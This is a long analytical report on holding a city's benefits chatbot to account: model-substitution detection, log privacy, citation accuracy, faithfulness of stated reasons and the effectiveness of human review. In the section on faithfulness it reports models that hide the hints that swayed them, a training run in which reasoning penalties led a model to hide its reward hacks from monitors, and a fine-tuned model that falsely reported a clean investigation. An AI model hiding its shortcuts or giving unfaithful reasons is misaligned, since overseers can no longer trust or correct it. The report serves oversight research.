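The fall in the average is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it seems. Wan and colleagues made many indicators stricter, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies it contacted submitted their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Reports the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those the companies wrote, partly because companies can reveal information that outsiders can't find. Even so, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs no longer discloses the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer names its compute provider.

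The total also weights every indicator equally, so a company gains as much by disclosing its water use as by explaining its version numbers. The paper gives two different scores for both Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). Wan and colleagues disclose that one of them took a job at Google after they had finalised the scores, and that another helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. More importantly for the contractor, the Index measures what companies tell the public. It does not test whether the disclosures are true, and a customer may be able to get more information by contract.

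### Is the named model the one that answered?

A record can name the wrong model version because the provider of a hosted model may change it without notice or send some requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that customers struggle to notice this because they see only the text that comes back, and a dishonest provider can recognise test questions and answer those with the genuine model.

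The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 resold connections with a program that identifies a model from its replies to chosen questions. Eleven failed the test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Two sold as GPT-5 gave replies resembling those of the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These figures are a good reason for the contractor to buy directly from the developer or an authorised host, though they do not show that official services cheat.

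Detection is harder when only some replies come from a substitute. Honest hosts also run the same model with different settings, so a difference in style proves little. API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues developed at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is a method designed for this problem. The tester sends a few hundred ordinary questions and runs its own copy of the claimed model to see how surprising that model finds each reply. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so unlikely tokens count for more. The tester then calculates

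z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance. If a reply should have a total surprise of 100 with a standard deviation of 8, and its actual total is 130, then z is 3.75.

The tester next adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, by picking the value that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model leaves a few replies with very high scores. Finally, the tester counts the replies with a z above 3 and compares the count with a limit. Mei and colleagues set the limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. In one test, the limit was five replies out of 200.

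Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 connections that they judged honest from the hosts' own descriptions and a short check. For each connection, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When one reply in ten came from another model, the method detected this with 200 questions at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The 200 questions cost less than 16 cents. Two older methods, which Mei and colleagues adapted for the comparison, detected nothing when one reply in ten came from another model.

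API-TAIL performed worst when the substitution resembled a silent version change. In one setting, with long replies on the developer's own platform, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the replies. The method also raised false alarms in 79% to 99% of audits of a host that openly adds its own instructions.

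The contractor may not be able to use API-TAIL, because the tester needs a copy of the model, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release copies of their leading models. Even if the contractor could use it, a positive result would not show which model wrote the reply to the resident, because the result is evidence about a batch rather than a single reply. The contractor could instead ask the chatbot's model the same questions every day and look for a shift in the replies, which can reveal that something changed but not what changed.

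A stronger check needs the provider's help. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue proof of which program ran, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests using them to show which model produced an output. Without such proof, the version field in the contractor's log records only what the provider claims it ran. The contractor should label the field as the provider's claim and store whatever identifier the provider returned with the answer.

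### Keeping logs without exposing residents

Fuller logs increase the risk to residents' privacy, since an employee could browse their conversations or a thief could publish them. The GDPR also prohibits organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it.

The conflict affects only some of the fields. The contractor can keep the model version, the instructions and the settings for years without exposing the resident, because they contain nothing about her. The main risk comes from her question, the answer and any tool call that looked up her file. The retrieved passages can also hint at what she asked, and the reviewer field may identify a caseworker.

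Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people may open. The system can record who opens the fuller log. This arrangement also helps with deletion, because erasing a conversation from a chained log would break the chain. The contractor can instead delete the text from the fuller log and leave its hash in place, so an auditor could still verify the rest of the main log.

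A hash cannot replace the conversation, however, because no one can recover the resident's question from it. The tribunal can only use it to check a transcript that she or someone else has saved. Hashing also does not make a short message anonymous, since someone who suspects what she asked can hash the likely wording and see whether it matches.

The city therefore needs to keep the text itself until the time limit for a case has passed, and a complaint should stop deletion of the record concerned. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect residents from a leak, but a resident who learned of the mistake in the second month, when the payment failed to arrive, would have no log to consult.

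## How far a model's citations and stated reasons can serve as an account

When the chatbot told the resident that she did not qualify, it could have linked to a page of benefit rules and given a reason, for example that her income was over the limit. She could have read both without access to the contractor's logs. Baker and Xiang, whose definition of accountability begins with a model that can justify its decisions, would count this in the chatbot's favour. Any reader can open the page and check whether it contains the rule, but reading the stated reason does not show whether it had anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

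### Citation recall and precision

Researchers judge citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that the cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. The table applies both measures to a hypothetical answer from the benefits chatbot.

| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
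| The payment helps tenants with their rent | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Applicants' income must be below a limit | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The city decides within three weeks | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Applications close on 30 June | 1 | 0 | No |
| You do not qualify | 0 | 0 | No |

The sources fully support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their claim, so precision is 67%. A builder who looks at only one measure can be misled. For example, if the chatbot kept only one citation, for the claim about rent, its precision would rise to 100% but its recall would fall to 20%.

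Published figures also depend on how strictly the definitions are applied. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses a language model as the judge. A sentence without a citation gets a recall score of zero if the judge decides that it makes a factual claim that needs one. The precision test is more lenient, because a passage passes even if it supports only some of the statement's key points.

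Neither measure weights claims by importance. An answer could have a recall of 80% when its only unsupported claim is "you do not qualify", which denies the resident her payment. No page contains that claim, because it follows from a rule combined with facts about her. Systems often make mistakes in this kind of inference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes STORM, an earlier system for writing cited reports, which scored about 85% on both measures. Most of its remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections that the sources did not support, rather than invented sources.

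### A monthly check of 400 answers

Suppose that the city draws 400 of the chatbot's 10,000 answers at random each month, and a caseworker compares every claim with the cited pages. In this invented example, the pages support every claim in 300 of the answers, or 75%. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 points. The true share for the month therefore probably lies between 71% and 79%, which means that between 2,100 and 2,900 answers contained at least one unsupported claim. If next month's result were 77%, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

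This check is stricter than recall, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If every answer contained five claims, and the pages had a 94.4% chance of supporting each one independently of the others, they would support all five in about 75% of answers (0.944⁵). The contractor could then correctly advertise 94% while the city correctly reported 75%, so the contract should specify which measure to use.

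Software can also check an answer before the resident sees it. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the reference documents support three of an answer's four claims, for a score of 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the system sends the answer to a person for review. Raising the threshold would stop more bad answers but also delay more good ones. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat the choice of threshold as an accountability decision and want whoever sets it to record the justification.

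### How well deployed assistants cite

The largest recent test concerns Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries at issue in the Munich case. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set, between 16 and 18 September 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. Agnoli and colleagues split the overviews into 24,060 statements and used a program called HallOumi to check the statements against the pages they cited. HallOumi could score 12,175 of the statements and classified 47.1% of those as supported by the cited pages.

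HallOumi was too strict. Human coders who checked 100 statements found support for 67, of which HallOumi had accepted 51, or 76.1%. It had also accepted 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If p is the true share of supported statements, then

0.761p + 0.091(1 − p) = 0.471

and p is about 0.567. This matches the corrected estimate that Agnoli and colleagues give, 56.7%. Their 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, although the program scored more than 12,000 statements, because the correction rests on so few human judgements. If the city used software for its monthly check, its margin of 4 points would likewise be too small unless people had also tested the software on a large sample.

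A further 20.8% of all the statements were factual claims with no citation. If these count as failures, as they would in *DEEPRUBRIC*, recall falls to about 40%. Google gave no citations in 17.6% of its overviews on high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained this advice. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches, which made uncited overviews more common. With shorter questions, the share of uncited overviews fell from 9.4% to 5.8%, but the study's main conclusions held.

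A claim that fails a citation check may still have a source. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests. They split answers based on web searches into single claims and found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the system and setting. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. For at least 15% to 20%, they found no support in any page, cited or uncited. A resident cannot tell whether a source is uncited or missing, but the contractor can if it has logged the retrieved passages.

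*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. Measures of citation support miss this problem when they assume that every cited page exists. Earlier tests that made this assumption put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. If one link in ten were fabricated and the checker skipped those links, counting them would lower an accuracy of 94% to about 85%. Amani and colleagues found fabricated addresses in only 1% to 2% of citations, so the rate seems to vary between systems and tests. The contractor can prevent most fabricated links by letting the chatbot link only to pages that its search has returned.

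Adding guidance on citing to a system's instructions can improve its citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tested this on AI-Q, a research system in which several agents search for material and write a report. With the guidance, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, and the quality of the reports did not change. The gain is modest compared with the uncertainty of 2 to 4 points on each figure, but the contractor could try the same fix without changing the model.

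Whoever tests a chatbot should test the product that residents use. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared how three public products and models that developers can access directly answered 1,140 mental-health prompts. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which the study paired with ChatGPT, searched the web for about half of its prompts. It cited 21 websites in English, whereas ChatGPT cited 641. Google's two counts were much closer, at 457 and 468. A contractor that tests the hosted model without the chatbot's search and instructions could therefore be measuring a very different system.

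*DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations in three AI search engines were accurate. Because it asked different questions and judged the answers differently, comparing its figures with the earlier ones does not show whether citations are improving.

### A supported answer can be wrong

Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model score each overview for accuracy and completeness against the physicians' criteria. These scores had almost no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews with citations scored 39.2%, and those without scored 40.4%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations: the cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or it may write the answer before finding pages to match. Their data cannot show which is correct. The last would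 matter most to a forum, because the citations would then not show where the answer came from.

Amani and colleagues found some relation between citation support and accuracy. A language model rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims on a scale up to 5. Claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 3.47, and claims with no support averaged 2.84. This result and that of Agnoli and colleagues can both hold, because Agnoli and colleagues scored whole answers. In their study, 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, which better citations for the remaining content would not supply. The ratings reported by Amani and colleagues are also rough, since the model and human raters were within one point of each other only 67% to 77% of the time.

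The city should not read its 75% as a measure of accuracy. If its own page contains last year's income limit, the chatbot can cite the page faithfully and still give the resident the wrong answer. The city therefore needs to compare the chatbot's answers separately with the rules in force. In a dispute, the resident could still use the citation to show the tribunal that the outdated rule was on the city's own website.

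### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A stated reason is faithful if it helped produce the output. Suppose the resident mentions that a caseworker thought she was not eligible. This remark leads the chatbot to say she is ineligible, but the reason it gives is that her income is too high. That reason is not faithful, even if it sounds convincing and her income is in fact over the limit.

A model may state its reasons in its answer or in a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Researchers test both with hints, and *Lie to Me* (2026) sets out the procedure. The researchers ask a model a question and record its answer and reasoning. They then ask the same question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. If it does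 not, the model has left out a reason that changed its answer.

*Lie to Me* applied this to 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, or about 29%. Some of these switches may be due to chance, and researchers can estimate how many by asking the original question several times.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mentioned a hint in their reasoning when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

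*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the reasoning and the visible answer separately in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed an open-weight model's answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only a third. The 88% figure does not show that models disclose more than they did in 2025, because the models differed and the study looked for keywords, which a model can repeat without stating that it relied on the hint. The gap between the reasoning and the answer is stronger evidence, since both came from the same runs. A forum that sees only the answer would miss more than half of these influences, so the contractor should log the written reasoning wherever the model's provider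 supplies it.

Hint experiments show only whether a model acknowledges an influence that researchers planted, and it may treat the ordinary influences on its answers differently. A model that does not mention the hint may still have relied partly on the reasons it gave, because the hint may have changed the answer only when the decision was already close.

### When training penalises the reasoning

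Written reasoning can also become less informative if developers train a model to make it look good. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

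During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

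The 61% fall measures how often certain words appeared, not how many shortcuts the model disclosed, so it is easy to misread. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 disclosed, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 disclosed. Disclosed shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

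*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to instructions, because some models can adjust their reasoning on request. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can still do this better than any current model, but nobody knew that at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. If the contractor behind the benefits chatbot rewarded reasons that residents found acceptable, the chatbot might give more acceptable reasons without changing how it decides.

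### Can a forum use a reason made up afterwards?

*Follow the Norm* argues that unfaithful reasons can still serve accountability. Like Bovens, it holds that a forum judges the explanation it is given, not the hidden process behind the conduct. A forum cannot observe an official's thoughts either. The study therefore treats a model's rationale as testimony, even if the model made it up after choosing what to do. The model is only a "proxy actor", so the people who trained and configured it remain responsible.

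To test whether rationales carry useful evidence, the researchers fine-tuned three small models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. They trained one version of each model on social norms about fairness and cheating, taken from a dataset built largely on Reddit discussions, and another on reversed, norm-breaking versions of those norms. The models then had to choose and justify an action in each of 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that favouritism had decided an appointment.

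The training changed the models' justifications. Without any special instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of the sampled cases and moral principles in another 40%. The norm-breaking version cited self-interest in 85%. In one case it reported that an investigation had found no issues, to "maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage". The Pixtral model shifted in the same direction, but its output was often incoherent. The Qwen model changed less, and about 70% of its rationales were still moral. Words frequent in the training data were also frequent in the outputs, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

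Instructions could reverse the effect. When the researchers told the norm-breaking LLaMA to be honest and fair, all its sampled rationales cited moral principles. When they gave the original model the opposite instruction, 85% of its sampled rationales cited self-interest. A rationale can therefore reveal something about how people configured a system, but it does not show whether the training or the instructions are to blame.

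The human coders read only 20 rationales per model in each of the nine conditions, so 85% means 17 out of 20. A single language model wrote the norm-breaking examples, which were also much longer than the others, so the tested models may have copied a style as well as a norm. The study is also inconsistent about which action is harmful, since its design treats keeping the secret as the safe choice but its results count concealment as misconduct. These problems don't undermine the finding that training can change a model's justifications. But the study did not test whether the stated reasons produced the actions, so its results cannot show that any particular rationale was faithful.

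How much a forum can learn from an unfaithful reason depends on what it is trying to decide. Bovens requires the answering party to explain its conduct and to justify it, and a reason made up afterwards may justify an answer without explaining it. If the tribunal only wants to know whether the resident qualifies, it can compare her income with the limit and ignore how the model reached its answer. The city needs to know what caused the mistake if it wants to prevent another. Suppose the chatbot said she didn't qualify because of her income, but had really relied on an outdated page about tenancies. The city might check her income, find it low enough and grant the payment, while the chatbot went on giving other residents wrong answers based on that page.

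A bad reason is more useful to a forum than a good one. If the chatbot told the resident that she did not qualify because she was born abroad, and the rules did not mention birthplace, the city would have to answer for giving her that reason, whatever had produced it. A reason that fits the rules would count much less in the city's favour, because a model can write one for an answer it reached on other grounds. *Follow the Norm* also found that its norm-breaking models gave some of the most explicit and consistent justifications, which would be harder to contest than vague or contradictory ones.

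A forum can also test a stated reason. The contractor could run the resident's question 100 times with her income above the limit and 100 times with it below, changing nothing else. If the chatbot refused her about as often in both versions, her income probably did not decide the answer. If the refusals stopped when her income was below the limit, income mattered, though something else may have mattered too. Reasons are also informative across many cases. If the chatbot repeatedly cited a rule that the city had abolished, the contractor would know to look for that rule in the chatbot's instructions and documents, even if it could not trust the reason in any single case.

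The comparison with human officials is weaker than *Follow the Norm* suggests. An official may also invent reasons after a decision, but a tribunal can question them, compare their story with their earlier notes and penalise a lie. Questioning the chatbot further only produces more text, which may be no more faithful than its first reply, and the chatbot cannot be the answering party anyway. Someone at the city office therefore has to check its reason and adopt or replace it. Once the head of benefits has signed a letter telling the resident that her income is too high, the tribunal can ask that person how the city knows.

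## How to test whether human review works

The city might tell the tribunal that its clerks check the chatbot's answers. A clerk who approves every answer without reading it still counts as a "human in the loop", which is often the reason organisations give for calling a system accountable. To judge the city's claim, the tribunal would need to know what the clerks do and how many errors they catch.

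### What a review has to specify

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers often mention a human reviewer without stating what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. The time allowed for each review matters too. The table gives a vague and a specific answer to each question for the benefits chatbot. The details are invented.

| Question | Vague answer | Specific answer |
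|---|---|---|
| What do the clerks review? | The chatbot's answers | 500 answers a month, drawn at random from the 10,000 |
| When? | Regularly | Within a day of the resident receiving the answer |
| With what information? | The answer | The question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the rules now in force |
| In how much time? | Whatever their other work leaves | Six minutes an answer |
| With what power to refuse? | They can raise concerns | They can send the resident a correction and suspend a topic until the contractor fixes it |

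Clerks who read answers after residents receive them can correct mistakes but cannot prevent them. If clerks had to approve all 10,000 answers a month first, at six minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, enough work for more than six full-time clerks. Residents would also have to wait, and the chatbot would save the city little. The city could instead hold back only the answers that tell someone they do not qualify. If there were 600 of these a month, checking them would take 60 hours.

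Chaturvedi and colleagues also distinguish substantive review, where the reviewer examines the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial review, a formal sign-off. They report repeated warnings that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent. In a substantive review, the clerk would open the benefit rules and compare them with the answer. The software can record whether the clerk opened the rules and for how long. A 20-second approval is good evidence of a ceremonial review, but a slow approval does not prove the clerk paid attention.

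### Why reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. The aid gave wrong advice on six other events, and the students followed that advice 3.92 times on average. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges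 were always right.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84. An organisation that looks only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that people and machine work well together, although the people do badly in the few cases where the machine fails, which are the cases the city employs reviewers for.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,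 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the study measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how well they work with a real product.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency among both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention, as they would for a clerk who reviews answers between phone calls.

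### Does it help to hold reviewers to account?

The city could try to make its clerks more careful by requiring them to answer for their reviews. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It concludes that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement.

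People tend to move towards their audience's view when they know it, so a clerk who knows that the head of benefits wants the chatbot to succeed has a reason to approve its answers. People who have already committed themselves to a position mostly look for ways to defend it. If the city asks for reasons only after a complaint, it will probably get a defence of the original decision. It would do better to tell clerks in advance that an experienced caseworker will ask them to explain a random selection of their decisions, including approvals.

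*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares accountability for process with accountability for outcomes. People who answer for their process may put their effort into looking rigorous, and the process can become a ritual. People who answer for outcomes may take the blame for events they could not control, or manipulate the figures. At Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. If clerks had to complete a checklist, they could tick every box without reading the answer. If the city judged them by their number of corrections, they could change harmless wording to raise the count.

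Studies of accountability as a remedy for automation bias have had mixed results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested it with two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the city should hold its clerks accountable for accuracy rather than for the number of answers they get through.

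Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots' performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in an analysis after the experiment. Feeling accountable may have made those pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report the feeling.

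Requiring people to justify their process can also fail to improve their judgements. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), participants had to justify their judgements in randomly selected trials. This lowered their confidence in those trials but changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgements. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) tested both kinds of accountability on moral judgements, and neither reduced people's bias in favour of their own interests. Neither study involved advice from a machine.

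### Experiments with language models

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a randomised trial that varied what doctors read about their responsibility. The trial had 96 doctors in four groups of 24. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases and then saw advice from the language model GPT-5.2. Doctors could revise a diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

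| What the doctors read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No special statement | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI side share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 20.7. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). But the doctors in that group were significantly worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

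The reminder is promising, but the groups were small and the cases came from an examination. Liu and Wu acknowledge that doctors might come to ignore reminders. The method also requires the doctor to make a diagnosis first, and it cannot catch a mistake that the doctor and the AI share. To use it, the city would have to ask clerks to decide whether a resident qualifies before they see the chatbot's answer, which would take longer.

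How an AI is described can also affect how people review its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and gave them five documents with built-in errors. The managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. On average, though, these labels had no significant effect.

The results differed among the 23% of managers whose organisations list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, those who read "AI employee" caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who read "AI tool", a fall of 16%. These figures imply that even those who read "AI tool" caught only about 44% of the errors. The "AI employee" label also led managers to assign about 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. The paper is a preliminary draft and the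 subgroup has at most 290 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

In this subgroup, managers who read "AI employee" also asked for another review more often, by 22 points. They may have been taking a sensible precaution or leaving the work to someone else. According to Success, a business magazine, 98% of managers in the control group asked for an additional review when it was free, but 45% did when it had a cost. If the city adds a second reviewer, the first clerk may rely on the second to find errors, and the second may assume the first has already checked.

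Raising the stakes has a limited effect. In an experiment with 863 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17.3 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11.0 points when something was. The advice also made people about 30 points less likely to withhold judgement, and higher stakes did not significantly change this. The clerks' review form should have an "unsure" option, but some clerks who should use it probably won't.

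Giving reviewers more text may not help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received an AI's recommendations while predicting incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

Feedback seems more useful. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answers and adjusted to how reliable their assistant was. In the second experiment, participants did not learn the answers, and by the final trials a helpful assistant had no more influence on them than an unhelpful one. Like the participants in the second experiment, the clerks usually aren't told when an answer they approved was wrong.

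None of these experiments compares people who must justify their process with people who must answer for their results. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) predicts that accountability for process will work better, provided the audience is legitimate and competent, but does not test this.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that a human reviewer changes or rejects. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose it, along with review time, as an indicator of human oversight, and note that researchers rarely measure it in deployed systems.

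Suppose the clerks review 500 of the chatbot's answers in a month and change 10, an override rate of 2%. If only 10 answers were wrong and the clerks found them all, both the chatbot and the review are working well. If 100 were wrong, the clerks missed 90, but the override rate is still 2%.

A high override rate can mislead as well, because many of the overrides may reject correct advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials, and they overrode it in 30.5%. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of their overrides were mistaken, and they still missed about 61% of the wrong advice. They made the right choice about whether to follow the AI in 63.9% of trials, whereas always following it would have been right in 75%.

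The experiment also compared different ways of presenting the advice. People overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice with one interface and 35.4% with another. But with the first interface they also overrode more of the correct advice, 32.2% compared with 22.6%. They were more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at recognising its mistakes.

### The planted-error test

In a planted-error test, the city puts known errors among the answers under review and counts how many the clerks catch. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes a similar measure for research on AI users, and also proposes measuring the time and effort they spend on checking.

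Suppose the city adds 50 wrong answers to the month's 500 and the clerks catch 20 of them, or 40%. For a sample this small, a suitable 95% interval is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught (0.4), n is the number of planted errors (50) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the clerks probably miss at least 46% of errors like these. The low override rate is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot is nearly always right. If all 10 changes were real corrections and the clerks caught real errors at the same 40% rate, the 500 answers contained about 25 errors, and 15 of them got through.

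The result depends on which errors the city plants. Suppose the clerks caught 15 of 20 wrong dates but only five of 30 missed exceptions to a rule. They would still have caught 20 of the 50 errors, but they would be fairly good at checking dates and poor at finding missed exceptions. The city should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes the chatbot has made, and report the results for each type.

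The test should also count how many correct answers the clerks change, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Someone other than the clerks' manager should choose the errors, because a manager who wants a good score could plant easy ones. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers of intelligence analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions.

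Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which may keep the clerks more alert than usual. Planting ten a month for five months would reduce this problem but delay the result. The city should tell the clerks that it runs such tests, but not which answers it planted, and should show them afterwards what they missed. The planted answers must never reach residents.

At six minutes each, 500 reviews take 50 hours, and the 50 planted answers add another five. If the city gave the clerks only half that time, they would have three minutes for each answer and might catch fewer errors. The test should therefore use the clerks' normal working conditions.

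Even careful clerks could do little for any one resident under this arrangement. If they review a random sample of 500 from 10,000 answers, the resident's wrong answer has a 5% chance of being reviewed. If the clerk then has a 40% chance of noticing the mistake, the overall chance of catching it is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Even if clerks noticed every mistake they reviewed, that chance would rise only to 5%. The city can use sampling to find the mistakes the chatbot makes often, but to protect individual residents it would have to check refusals before sending them.

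### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect when it malfunctions
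- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the other high-risk duties, this duty starts in December 2027.

Article 14 covers most of what the city has to specify about its review, including the power to refuse. But it does not set a minimum time for each review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that researchers have not yet supplied detailed criteria for substantive oversight. The city could therefore write a procedure that appears to comply without knowing whether its clerks notice mistakes.

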